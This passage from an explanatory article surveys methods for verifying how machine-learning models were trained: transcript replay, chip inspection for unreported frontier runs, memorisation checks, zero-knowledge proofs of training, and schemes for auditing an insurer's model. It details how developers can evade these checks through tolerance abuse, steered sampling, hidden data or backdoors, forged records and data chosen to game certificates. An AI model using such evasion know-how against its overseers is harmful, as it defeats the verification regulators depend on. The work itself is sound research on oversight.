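Adding 42 and 17 counts the North Bend brewery twice and both South Bend businesses once. Subtracting the South Bend total of 35 leaves 24, which is twice the brewery's employment, so the brewery employs 12 people. Noise in the totals would have made this calculation unreliable. Without noise, the Bureau has to find and withhold every combination of totals that reveals someone's data, which becomes harder as it publishes more tables.

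The order has already affected public data. Quinterno (2026) reports in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* that the Bureau has indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey, its large annual survey. Abowd expects most mapmakers would find coarsened redistricting data unusable. The Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027, which will let users judge how much local detail remains.

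## Can training records prove that a run happened as described?

Verified code and a correct privacy proof help the regulator only if the insurer actually used that code to train its model. The most direct check is to repeat the training. To make this possible, the insurer can keep a *training transcript*, which records the data order, settings, random seeds and *checkpoints* (copies of the weights saved during training). Repeating whole runs is expensive, and a regulator that did this for every company would need as much computing power as all of them combined, so in most proposals the verifier *replays* only a sample of the run.

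### Logging a run and replaying parts of it

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) set out the basic method in *Proof-of-Learning*. They wanted to settle disputes over stolen models, since a thief has the weights but no record of how they were trained, and to check training done on hired computers.

During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every k steps. It also logs the settings, a list of the records in each batch, and a hash of those records. Afterwards it encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.

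The verifier first checks that the starting weights look like random draws from the declared distribution. Without this check, a thief could present stolen weights as a random start. A standard statistical test is sensitive enough, because one image classifier's weights failed it after an average of seven training steps. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own transcript.

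The verifier then picks some segments of the run. For each one, it loads the first checkpoint, repeats the k steps with the logged data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two sets of weights rarely match exactly, so the verifier accepts any distance below a tolerance δ.

Jia and colleagues measured how far honest replays drift from the original run. They trained an image classifier for 78,000 steps, then trained it again with the same starting weights, data order and settings. The two final models were about 96% as far apart as two models trained independently. When they replayed one step at a time from the saved weights, the largest error was about 0.1% of the distance between independently trained models. Rounding differences build up over a long run, so a verifier has to replay short segments.

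Replaying segments exposes data. The insurer can publish only hashes at first and reveal insurance claims when the regulator asks for a segment, but each new request can reveal more claims. If the regulator replays 2.5% of each of 20 passes, and the insurer reshuffles the claims before each pass, the regulator will see about 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 40%, of all claims.

### The trouble with a tolerance

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a record would take at least as much computation as training the model. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) refuted this claim. All seven inventors of proof-of-learning co-wrote the paper.

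The main faulty assumption was that a tolerance δ can separate honest rounding differences from false steps. If δ is too small, the verifier rejects honest developers, and if it is too large, false steps can pass as noise. Choosing the best value requires a precise model of how hardware noise spreads through training, which nobody has. Exact replay would remove the need for a tolerance.

The original method also relied on the assumption that the largest weight changes are the most suspicious, so the verifier checked those segments first. A developer who knows this rule can influence which segments are checked. The verifier can prevent this by choosing segments at random after the developer has committed to the record.

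Even with both repairs, proving that faking a training record takes a lot of computation would require new mathematics. The proof would have to show that someone who already has the final weights can't construct a convincing path to them with less computation than training takes. A neural network's error function has many valleys, and many paths may lead into each. Whether the final weights determine the path is an open problem in learning theory. Fang and colleagues conclude that a provably robust version requires a better understanding of how deep learning works. They see commitments made before training as a promising way to establish who had the model first.

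### Runs that nobody reported

A transcript covers only the run the developer chooses to report. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to find unreported runs too, so they could enforce rules on very large models, such as limits on computing power or on certain kinds of data.

Under his proposal, firmware on each specialised AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory and store a hash of it. The developer would have to produce a transcript that accounts for every snapshot. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. They would check for tampering because an owner with unlimited physical access could probably defeat a chip's protections. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards to make sure nobody builds up a secret stock.

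The number of chips that must be inspected depends on what share of the stock a run uses. Suppose a forbidden run uses a tenth of a company's chips for a month, and each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. About 95% of the chips used will hold at least one snapshot from the run, so a randomly chosen chip has a 9.5% chance of revealing it. Inspecting 24 chips gives a 90% chance of finding the run. For a run of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations hidden among ten million advanced chips worldwide, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors would be enough, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

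To protect trade secrets, the developer would initially hand over only hashes of its transcript. It would then load the real data and weights onto a *trusted cluster*, a small group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster would check the hashes, replay the chosen segments and report the result. This would also suit the insurer, because its regulator would never need to see the claims files.

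The transcript check is the weak part of the plan. Someone cheating in an ownership dispute lacks the real transcript and wants to spend less than training costs, but a developer hiding a forbidden run has the real transcript and might spend twice what training costs to disguise it. Shavit found no method proven secure against such a developer. The existing checks were heuristics, which catch known kinds of false records but don't rule out new ones. He suggested that governments keep some of their checks secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

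### Testing whether the data match the weights

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked on the part of this problem that concerns data. They combined four checks:

| Check | What it catches | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight change in each segment | Two runs spliced together, or extra data concentrated in a few segments | Small or well-spread changes |
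| Memorisation | Invented checkpoints, or declared data that the developer left out | Undeclared extra data |
| Random seed derived from the data | Data or starting weights chosen to lead to a particular model | Unusable when the data aren't known in advance |
| Replay | Extra data in the replayed segments | All other segments |

The memorisation check relies on a finding by Choi and colleagues that a language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and that this advantage slowly fades. If the insurer really trained on the records it claims to have used between two checkpoints, the model's predictions for those records should improve sharply between them. In tests on GPT-2, a small language model, the check used only 1% of the data and reliably distinguished complete segments from ones where the developer had left out as little as 5%.

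The seed check hashes the whole dataset and uses the result to generate the starting weights and the data order. Changing one record changes both, so a developer can't adjust the data afterwards to fit a model it already has. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model learns by trial and error and produces much of its data during training.

Checking for extra data is harder because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. Choi and colleagues added computer code, equal to 5% of the declared data, to one segment of GPT-2's training. The memorisation check did not detect the addition, but replaying the segment revealed the difference. A modest addition to a few segments would probably go undetected, so the method can't rule out a planted backdoor or a few copyrighted books. The new checks use only about 1.3% as much computation as training, but replay requires more.

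### Training Witnesses: a record of every step

Liu and Sharma published their system, Training Witnesses, in September 2026. It records every step instead of occasional checkpoints and moves the replays from the verifier's machine to the developer's.

Before each step, the software records fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser's running totals, and a hash of the batch. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and totals. It then uses the record so far to calculate a random number that determines whether it replays the step. Because the result is recorded before this number is calculated, the developer can't find out which steps will be checked and then cheat only on the others. The software signs each entry with a single-use key, and each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so later edits break the chain.

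The record also contains a hash of the program that carries out each step, and the software measures the program's size. Without a size limit, a developer could build undeclared data into the program.

Storing all the weights at every step would take far too much space, so the fingerprint is a *sketch*. In a toy version, a model has three weights a, b and c, and the record contains only the total 2a + 3b + 5c. Changing any single weight changes the total, so anyone altering the model without changing the total must change at least two weights. The real sketch stores several such totals for each row of weights. If there are l totals per row, a change that leaves the sketch intact must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row. Unlike ordinary hashes, the totals can also be compared approximately, which allows for small rounding differences when a verifier recomputes them from the finished model.

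The verifier receives the record and the final model. It checks the signatures, that each step starts where the previous one ended, and that the software replayed the right steps with matching results. Finally, it recomputes the sketch of the final model and looks for it in the record. The verifier never has to train anything, and it can search the record for particular passages of training text.

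### How many false steps get through?

If the software replays each step with probability p and a replay always exposes a false step, the probability that k false steps all escape is

(1 − p)^k

| False steps | Escape at p = 1% | Escape at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 0.7% | less than one in a billion |

Random replay is therefore likely to catch widespread cheating but can easily miss a few false steps. At a 1% replay rate, if the insurer trained for 80,000 steps and falsified 1% of them, it would have about a 0.03% chance of escaping detection. If it slipped undeclared data into only ten steps, it would probably go undetected.

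The calculation assumes the developer gets only one attempt. With 100 false steps, a developer who could secretly restart would need fewer than three attempts on average to pass. Liu and Sharma therefore have the verifier register a unique number for each run and treat an abandoned run as a failure.

It also assumes that a replay exposes every false step, which their soundness theorem doesn't establish. During a replay, the software compares the sketches, the full running totals and one randomly chosen weight. If a false step changes the weights in a way that affects neither the sketch nor the totals, only the comparison of that one weight can reveal it. For this worst case, the theorem gives an upper limit on the escape probability of roughly

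(1 − p · g/n)^k

Here n is the number of weights and g is the smallest number of weights that someone could change without affecting the sketch. With p = 1%, g = 100 and n = 100 million, the upper limit on the chance that 500 false steps all go undetected is above 99.999%, so the theorem provides almost no protection. The 37% and 0.7% figures apply only to changes that show up in the sketch or the running totals.

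Experiments suggest that the worst case is hard to exploit. Liu and Sharma tried to alter how a model with 100 million weights behaved on selected text without changing its sketch, but the sketch still detected every altered model they reported. They also added, removed and replaced training data, and the system almost always detected the changes when they were large enough for known poisoning attacks to work. This is good evidence that the system resists the attacks they tried, but someone may find a better one.

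They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. It made training the largest of these take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory. Shavit had warned that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than 20%. The tests used one or two processors, but developers train the largest models on many thousands, so the overhead at that scale is unknown.

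The biggest weakness is that the developer's own computer runs the checks. The signing keys are inside the scrambled program, and the scheme assumes the developer can't forge or alter that program. Liu and Sharma call some of the program's protections "best-effort". They gave the software to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, which failed to forge a record in eight hours, but they didn't commission a professional security audit. A dishonest developer could spend months trying. The theorem assumes a stronger but slower safeguard, such as a cryptographic proof that the checking program ran correctly. A regulator that doubts the scrambled program could also replay some steps on its own machines.

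### Replaying to the last digit

Exact replay on another machine is difficult because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its additions. In common 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the computer rounds the first sum back to 100,000,000, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between chips and even between runs on the same chip. Training is *deterministic* if the software fixes every such choice, so that the same inputs always give the same bits. Training Witnesses largely avoids the problem by replaying each step immediately on the machine that ran it.

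Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) showed in *ReplayAudit* that separate replays can also match exactly. They studied the case where a client pays a company to fine-tune a language model. Using fixed arithmetic rules, they reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, although the steps changed only a small set of added weights. Each checkpoint had to include the optimiser's running totals, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data, because leaving out any of these can make the replay diverge.

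Their auditor chooses which steps to check only after the company has sealed its records. If it checks 10 of 200 steps at random, it has a 5% chance of finding a false step when there is only one, and a 41% chance of finding at least one when there are ten. Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by concentrating on steps with unusual reported errors or weight changes. Compared with purely random checks, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered step sizes. It lengthened audits by 38% when the company had skipped steps, which looked normal in the records. To save time this way, the auditor would have to know what kind of cheating to expect.

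Few engineers expect to keep a whole fleet of machines deterministic without significant drawbacks. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *OVIG* that chips differ in the order they add numbers, how they combine operations and how they mix levels of precision. Software can force them to agree, but this slows them down and may change the training. When Jia and colleagues turned on the deterministic options in PyTorch, a popular training program, one classifier trained much more slowly and lost over a percentage point of accuracy. Its full replay still drifted more than half as far from the original as an unrelated model, and for a larger classifier the options didn't reduce the drift at all. Newer tools may help. Xia and colleagues mention Hawkeye, a program that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia's graphics chips on an ordinary processor.

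Su and colleagues keep a tolerance but compare gradients instead of weights. They look at the whole spread of differences, because a single distance could hide a large change in a few places. They first run the declared training honestly on various chips to learn how much the gradients normally differ. In tests on ten types of graphics processor, the method wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest segments, and none of the attacks they tried succeeded. Their tolerance is better calibrated than the original one, but it is still based on experiments, and they exclude attacks on the optimiser's running totals.

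Even an exact match confirms only the part of the process that the verifier re-runs. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes reinforcement-learning records in which a verifier can replay every action and get the same response from the environment. A matching replay shows that nobody has altered the record, but not that the declared training method produced it. To check the method, the verifier must also recompute the weight updates.

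### Paying others to check

A regulator without the hardware to replay a training run could pay others to do it. In a *refereed* design, two rival companies run the same training and commit to the weights after every step. If their final weights match, the regulator accepts them. If not, a referee looks for the first step where they differ. In a run of 4,000 steps, the referee compares the commitments for step 2,000, then searches the second half if they match or the first half if they don't, and keeps halving the range in the same way. After twelve comparisons, one disputed step remains, and the referee recomputes only that step.

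The result is right as long as at least one of the two companies is honest. The training must also be deterministic, or two honest companies would get different results because of rounding. Verde and OVT, two systems that Xia and colleagues cite, combine deterministic training with this kind of arbitration.

Other designs avoid repeating the whole training run. In Su and colleagues' design, a paid committee replays random segments of the run after the trainer has committed to its results. The trainer loses a deposit if the committee finds a violation. In their tests, the design added 14.3% to the computation needed for training. It works only if most committee members are honest and the trainer cares about money.

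Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, also try to make cheating unprofitable instead of impossible. Suppose a contractor could save $100,000 by skipping a tenth of a training run, and random checks would catch this half the time. Cheating loses money on average if getting caught costs more than $200,000 in lost fees and deposit. The scheme requires trainers to use assigned random seeds, which removes most of the variation that the original tolerance allowed for. Machines that round differently still need a very small tolerance. As the number of passes through the data, E, grows, the share of the work that verifiers repeat shrinks roughly in proportion to (log E)/E.

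If almost every trainer is honest, paid verifiers can save effort by approving everything without checking, and they will rarely be wrong. Zhao and colleagues address this incentive problem with a "capture-the-flag" scheme that rewards verifiers for checking even when nobody cheats.

These payments suit a client who hires a contractor, because the contractor is mainly tempted to save computing time. The insurer trains its own model and might gain far more by hiding a flaw from the regulator than by skipping steps. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the deposit has to exceed whatever the trainer could gain by cheating, but a regulator can only guess at that amount. Their system also doesn't keep the data private in a dispute, so the committee could see policyholders' medical details. The insurer could run the replays on a trusted cluster like the one Shavit proposed, or offer a zero-knowledge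 proof of training, which the verifier can check without replaying anything.

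## What does a zero-knowledge proof of training prove, and what does it cost?

With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the regulator needs neither the claims files nor a trusted cluster. The insurer publishes commitments to its dataset D, its random seed s and its final weights M, along with the training program and its settings. It then proves that it knows hidden values that match the commitments and satisfy

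M = Train(D, s)

The proof shows that the declared procedure produces these weights from the dataset D. It doesn't guarantee that the claims in D are genuine, because the developer chooses the training data, as Luck and colleagues point out.

Some proofs with similar names don't cover training. In *zkLLMPoT*, which has "proof of training" in its title, the developer commits to a finished language model, the auditor then picks some test passages, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. A model trained on undeclared data could pass just as easily.

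### One training step as a proof

Suppose a model predicts the cost of a claim as w · x, where x describes the damage and w is the model's only weight. At the start of a step, w is 3, and the batch holds one claim with x = 2 and a true cost of y = 10. The *forward pass* computes the prediction and its error. The *backward pass* uses the error to compute the gradient, which here is the error times x. The update then changes the weight, using a step size of 1/8.

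| Part of the step | Equation | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass: prediction | p = w · x | 6 = 3 · 2 |
| Forward pass: error | e = p − y | −4 = 6 − 10 |
| Backward pass: gradient | g = e · x | −8 = −4 · 2 |
| Update | 8 · w_new = 8 · w − g | 32 = 24 + 8 |

The insurer commits to all these numbers and proves that the four equations hold. The regulator can check additions using only the commitments, because multiplying two of the toy commitments described earlier gives a commitment to the sum of their contents. To check multiplications, the regulator needs a further proof.

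Most of the work in a large model goes into multiplying *matrices*, which are tables of numbers. Checking such a product is much easier than computing it. If A, B and C each have 1,000 rows and columns, computing A · B takes a billion multiplications. To check that the result is C, a verifier can pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, r, and test whether

A · (B · r) = C · r

This takes three million multiplications, and if C is wrong anywhere, the two sides almost certainly differ. Many proofs of training use a related method called *sumcheck*, which works on committed matrices. The random numbers must be chosen after the developer commits, or the developer could prepare a false product that passes. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), since renamed VeriLoRA, derives them by hashing everything the developer has committed to so far, so the regulator doesn't have to take part and anyone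 can check the proof later.

Exponentials and similar operations don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications, so a public table lists their allowed inputs with the matching outputs. The developer proves that each hidden input-output pair appears in the table.

The new weights from one step are the old weights of the next, so the proofs of both steps refer to the same commitment. To avoid handing over 4,000 separate proofs, the developer can fold them together. The proof of step 2 also shows that a valid proof of step 1 exists, the proof of step 3 does the same for step 2, and so on, so the last proof covers the whole run.

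### What existing systems cost

In 2023 Garg and colleagues built the first practical system for proving the training of *logistic regression*, a simple formula that weighs features to answer a yes-or-no question. *zkDL* (2023) handled neural networks by proving many layers and training steps in parallel. Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). It proves each step as training proceeds, so the developer needn't decide the number of steps in advance. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model was trained privately with DP-SGD.

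Systems for language models have focused on *LoRA*, which fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training a small set of added ones. The figures for the first three systems in the table come from a comparison in *zkLLMPoT*.

| System | What the proof covers | Model size | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg (2023) | Whole run | 1,000 weights | 10 minutes, plus 1 hour for commitments | 350 MB | 30 seconds |
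| Kaizen (2024) | One step | 10 million weights | 15 minutes, plus 4 for commitments | 1.6 MB | 0.13 seconds |
| Confidential-DPproof (2024) | Whole private run | 41,000 weights | 100 hours | None to pass on | 100 hours |
| VeriLoRA (2025) | One LoRA step on one text | 3–13 billion weights | 2–4 minutes, plus 3–9 for commitments | 136–233 MB of commitments | 2–4 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | Whole LoRA run | Added weights of a language model | 17–31 seconds per step | 4–6 MB | Under 0.2 seconds |
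| zkLLMPoT (2026) | One test, no training | 1.1–1.5 billion weights | 41–59 seconds, plus 2–3 minutes for commitments | 17–20 MB | 0.4 seconds |

Checking a proof takes little computation in most of these systems, but the developer's work grows with every training step. One pass over the insurer's million claims takes 4,000 steps. At Kaizen's 15 minutes per step, proving all 4,000 would take 41 days. At VeriLoRA's speed, proving 4,000 steps would take 13 to 37 days, including the commitments, if each step used a single text.

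*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* would need only 19 to 35 hours for the same number of steps. Its figures deserve some caution because the paper also includes long passages on unrelated Wi-Fi sensing work. The zkLLMPoT times are sums of separate benchmarks on artificial numbers, not measurements of a complete proof.

Other kinds of model need their own proofs. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) covers recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, and *ZKBoost* covers the tree-based models that suit tables of insurance claims.

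### Why the developer must not pick the random numbers

A proof that M = Train(D, s) is equally valid for any seed s. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues trained 1,000 models that differed only in their seeds and compared them with a reference model. Choosing among these seeds could reverse up to 13.4% of the predictions that the reference model made with some confidence. An insurer could therefore pick a seed that produces a model that denies certain claims, and still give a valid proof of honest training. The proof assumes that the seed is random, and using a seed that the insurer can't control restores that assumption.

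Under differential privacy the seed matters even more, because the noise is what protects people. A developer who controlled the noise could keep it small or pick whichever noise gave the most accurate model. But if the regulator chose the noise, it could subtract it and learn about individual policyholders. Shamsabadi and colleagues solve this by having both sides contribute:

1. The insurer commits to a random string of bits, k.
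2. The regulator sends back a random string of its own, r, and signs a hash of r and the insurer's commitment.
3. The seed s has a 0 wherever k and r agree and a 1 wherever they differ. If k is 1011 and r is 0110, then s is 1101.

The insurer can't steer s because it fixed k before seeing r, and the regulator can't work out s because k stays hidden. The insurer later proves that it used the seed built from the signed values.

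A public generator turns the seed into all the random numbers for training. For every step, the insurer proves that the batch follows from the seed, that it clipped each record's gradient, and that it added the generator's noise at the agreed level. Clipping takes a lot of computation to prove because the proof has to include every record's gradient and its length, whereas ordinary training needs only one gradient for the whole batch.

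In their main experiment, Shamsabadi and colleagues certified a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at ε = 0.55 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The classifier was 91% accurate, and training with the proof took about 100 hours. It was a logistic regression on features of the photographs, so the certificate doesn't cover any network that produced those features.

The system also forms batches by shuffling the records, which Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge doesn't fully match the privacy accounting. They treat the correctness of the accounting as outside their scope. A verifier can therefore be sure that the developer ran these steps with this noise, but not that the steps give ε = 0.55. Using independent random batches or recalculating ε for shuffled ones would fix the mismatch.

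*VeriDP* proves every DP-SGD update separately and combines the proofs as training proceeds. The regulator can then check individual updates as well as the final privacy claim.

### Checking the result instead of the route

For some models, the developer can leave the training steps out of the proof and prove only that the final weights are close to the best possible ones. Suppose a model with one weight has the error (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3. At w = 3.01, the slope of the error is 0.02. The slope changes by 2 for every unit of w, so the lowest point can't be more than 0.02 ÷ 2 = 0.01 away. This proof needs only the slope at the final weight, however many steps the training took.

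Tan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to models with many weights. Developers often add a penalty for large weights, of strength λ, which guarantees that the error curves upwards at least that strongly in every direction. Then

distance from the best weights ≤ length of the gradient / λ

The developer proves that the gradient is small. The random seed no longer matters, because every honest run ends near the same point. The calculation that had to be proved was up to 246 times smaller than a whole training run.

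In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, Bell, Thudi and colleagues use this idea to certify differential privacy. Their algorithm works in rounds (16 for 60,000 records), with the first using half the records, the second a quarter, and so on. In each round, the developer finds weights that nearly minimise the error on that round's records plus a penalty for moving away from the previous round's result. The penalty grows from round to round and prevents any single record from shifting the minimum far, so the developer can hide the shift with a modest amount of noise, which is then added to the weights.

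The regulator only has to verify that the gradient was short at the end of each round and that the noise was genuine. Each record belongs to one round, so the proof includes only one gradient per record.

Bell and colleagues completed the verification for the MNIST digits in about 3 hours on a laptop, which they compare with roughly 100 hours for Confidential-DPproof. Based on their timings, the 60,000 gradients took about 2.8 hours and the noise took a few seconds.

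The comparison is rough. The older system verified 4,096 × 55 = 225,280 gradients, less than four times as many as the new one, so the number of gradients explains only a small part of the difference. The new method also needs far less noise, but its test used different hardware and a smaller model, with 784 weights instead of about 41,000. The 100 hours in Shamsabadi and colleagues' abstract is also for CIFAR-10, not MNIST.

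Bell and colleagues describe their verification as less work than training because it involves fewer gradients. It still takes much longer, because proving a gradient is far slower than computing one. Training took under 20 seconds on a graphics processor. At the same speed per gradient, verifying a million insurance claims would take about 46 hours.

Their method works only for convex (single-valley) problems, which rules out neural networks. A small gradient doesn't show which of a network's many valleys the weights are in, and changing one record could move the result to another. A developer could use the method for the last layer of a network it had trained on other data. Bell and colleagues' test program also requires the verifier to take part in the proof, although their design would let the public check it if the random numbers came from a trusted public source.

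### Exact proofs of inexact arithmetic

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, like the hours on a clock. Every result is exact, and the order of additions makes no difference. Graphics processors round their results as they go. Existing systems therefore scale each value and round it to a whole number. At a scale of 1,000, for example, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 123. The proof describes this whole-number run, not the run that a graphics processor would have carried out.

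This does little harm if the developer releases the weights from the whole-number run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports that its approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2–3%. But a developer who has already trained a model on graphics processors can't certify its weights this way, because a whole-number rerun would round differently from the first step onwards and end with different weights.

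The shortcut for matrix products also fails with rounding. A · (B · r) and C · r add numbers in different orders, so they can differ slightly even when C is exactly what the processor computed, and the check would then reject honest developers.

### Could a frontier run have a proof?

Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, which would turn a $100 million run into a $50 trillion one. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite that estimate and respond with a blueprint that they expect to add only 2–10% to the cost.

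Their proofs split each number into its sign, digits and scale, and show that the processor rounded as the technical standard requires. Proving one multiplication and addition takes about 90 elementary equations. Checking a single large matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta language model with 405 billion weights, would take about 50 trillion, so the blueprint checks only random samples.

Before training, the developer commits to the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, the processors hash six intermediate results per layer at every step. A separate device hashes the traffic between machines, which makes it harder to invent a run. Once these hashes are final, the auditor picks steps and individual numbers at random. The developer recomputes that part of the run and proves that the chosen numbers follow from the committed ones.

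| Item | Projected share of a $100 million run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight processors |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate |
| Proofs for the auditor | About 0.3% | Estimate |

The blueprint looks so much cheaper mainly because it proves much less. Its proof budget covers ten complete steps in a run of 100,000 and 10,600 smaller checks. If 1% of the steps were false, the ten complete proofs would have about a 10% chance of including a false step. About 100 of the smaller checks would also fall on false steps, but most of them test only one operation each.

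The auditor samples 4,605 numbers from a matrix product. This almost certainly reveals an error that affects 1% of the product's numbers, but misses an error that affects 0.1% of them about 1% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues concede that they have no firm theorem for errors that affect less than 1% of the numbers.

Sampling works well against large-scale fraud. If a developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, half of the steps would use undeclared records, and seven random checks would expose this with 99% probability. If it used 10% more than it declared, 49 checks would reach the same probability. The blueprint would therefore suit a limit on total computing power better than a promise that a few particular books were left out.

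Much of what the blueprint describes hasn't been built yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and hope for a working prototype within about three years. They consider one problem the riskiest because failing to solve it could force them to redesign the whole protocol. Nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a complete language model in the arithmetic that processors use. Kaizen proved backward passes for a network with 10 million weights, but it used whole-number arithmetic.

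Engineers would also have to build a network device that hashes traffic at 400 billion bits per second or more, and develop a reliable way to match that traffic to the model's internal numbers. Deterministic training needs work too. The 1.6–8.2% measurement doesn't cover *tensor parallelism*, a common technique that splits each layer across several processors. Current deterministic settings for tensor parallelism reduce the speed of communication between processors by 64–89%.

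The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time. The network device can't monitor traffic between processors inside one machine. Faulty hardware would also cause an estimated 100 to 1,000 random errors in a run of this size, and the auditor has no established way to tell these from tampering.

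### How long a proof stays convincing

Policyholders may dispute a decision years after the insurer trained its model, so the regulator needs to know how long the proof can be trusted. That depends on the hardness assumption behind it. Liao and colleagues and *zkLLMPoT* both assume that the *discrete logarithm* problem for elliptic curves is hard.

In the toy commitment, the insurer published 18, the remainder when 2⁵ × 3⁷ is divided by 23. The discrete logarithm is 8, because 2⁸ leaves a remainder of 3. Anyone who knows this can lower the power of 3 by one and raise the power of 2 by eight without changing the result, which gives 2¹³ × 3⁶. The remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so 2² × 3⁶ also gives 18. An insurer that found the discrete logarithm could therefore claim that it had committed to 2 instead of 5.

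In *PAC to the Future*, Repetto, Sheybani and colleagues (2026) point out that proofs based on elliptic curves would not be secure against quantum computers. They use *zk-STARKs* instead, which need only a secure hash function. zk-STARKs also avoid the secret starting values that many elliptic-curve systems need, which a dishonest party could keep and use to forge proofs. However, zk-STARK proofs are larger than the shortest elliptic-curve proofs, which take up only about 128 bytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base their blueprint on RISC Zero, which also uses zk-STARKs.

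The security of many quantum-resistant signatures relies on the difficulty of problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A new attack on these problems could undermine a certificate if a lattice-based signature were the only evidence of who issued it and when, even though the attack would not directly weaken a proof based on elliptic curves or hash functions.

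The date matters because a later breakthrough doesn't make an old proof false. If the regulator can show that it received the proof before anyone could have forged it, the proof is still good evidence. But after the breakthrough, the insurer could open the old commitment to any data or weights it liked, so it could no longer use that commitment to prove anything new about the originals. Proofs that must last should therefore use hash functions from the start. If the insurer has already used elliptic curves, it can keep its files and, while the old commitment is still binding, prove that a new hash-based commitment contains the same data and weights.

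## What does a valid proof establish when the developer chose the training data?

Every step of a proof of training can be valid even if a dishonest developer chose the data to produce the model it wanted. In ordinary *data poisoning*, an outsider corrupts the data and the developer tries to detect it, but here the developer is hiding its own manipulation from a regulator who sees neither the data nor the model.

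In July 2026 Luck and colleagues reported how far a certified model's behaviour can differ from what its certificate suggests. Using public datasets on subjects such as employment, credit and crime, they compared each model's results on the audit data with its results on new cases from the same population.

| Measure | On the audit data | On fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a decision tree | Over 99% | Under 30% |
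| Accuracy of a neural network | 89% | 70% |
| Gap between the sexes in favourable decisions | Close to 0 | Close to 100 percentage points |
| Share of applications denied | About the same as an honest model | Close to 100% |

For yes-or-no decisions, 30% accuracy is worse than flipping a coin. The model in the last row denied almost everyone outside the audit but was still right about 60% of the time, because about 60% of the cases called for a denial. Luck and colleagues' results are strongest for decision trees, where they also have a mathematical proof. They call their evidence on neural networks preliminary.

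Such audits assume independence, which fails when an auditor uses a public benchmark or shows the developer the test cases too early. Knowing a small part of the test cases can be enough to break it. Checking whether the training data look representative doesn't solve the problem. Two standard statistical tests, which compare averages and spreads, never flagged the manipulated datasets, and Luck and colleagues proved that a broad class of similar tests can fail in the same way.

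They also examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly exposed. In three of the six, the weakness is part of the design. Confidential-PROFITT, which certifies fairness, relies on the developer to commit to its real training data. P2NIA lets the developer supply the audit data, and Confidential-DPproof certifies privacy on records that the developer chose. The other three are exposed if the auditor uses public test data, an option their designers suggest.

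Of the three schemes that held up, one makes the developer commit to its model before the customer reveals the test set. The other two, OATH and FairProof, check how the deployed model treats real customers. Even these three schemes prove something only about the cases they check. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in all nine schemes may be sound, and that the problem is how people interpret the certificates.

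### Commit first, sample second, prove third

For accuracy and fairness, the repair is mostly a matter of order:

1. The insurer commits to its finished model.
2. The regulator draws fresh claims at random from the population and sends them to the insurer.
3. The insurer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model's error rate on these claims is below a pass mark.

The insurer can no longer fit the model to the test. The regulator doesn't need a proof of training, because the guarantee holds however the insurer produced the model.

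Since the model is fixed before the regulator draws the claims, each claim is an independent trial of it. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that the error rate on n claims misses the true rate by a margin of m or more:

Pr[ |observed rate − true rate| ≥ m ] ≤ 2 · exp(−2nm²)

With 10,000 claims and a margin of 0.02, 2nm² is 8, and the limit is 2 · e⁻⁸, or about 0.0007.

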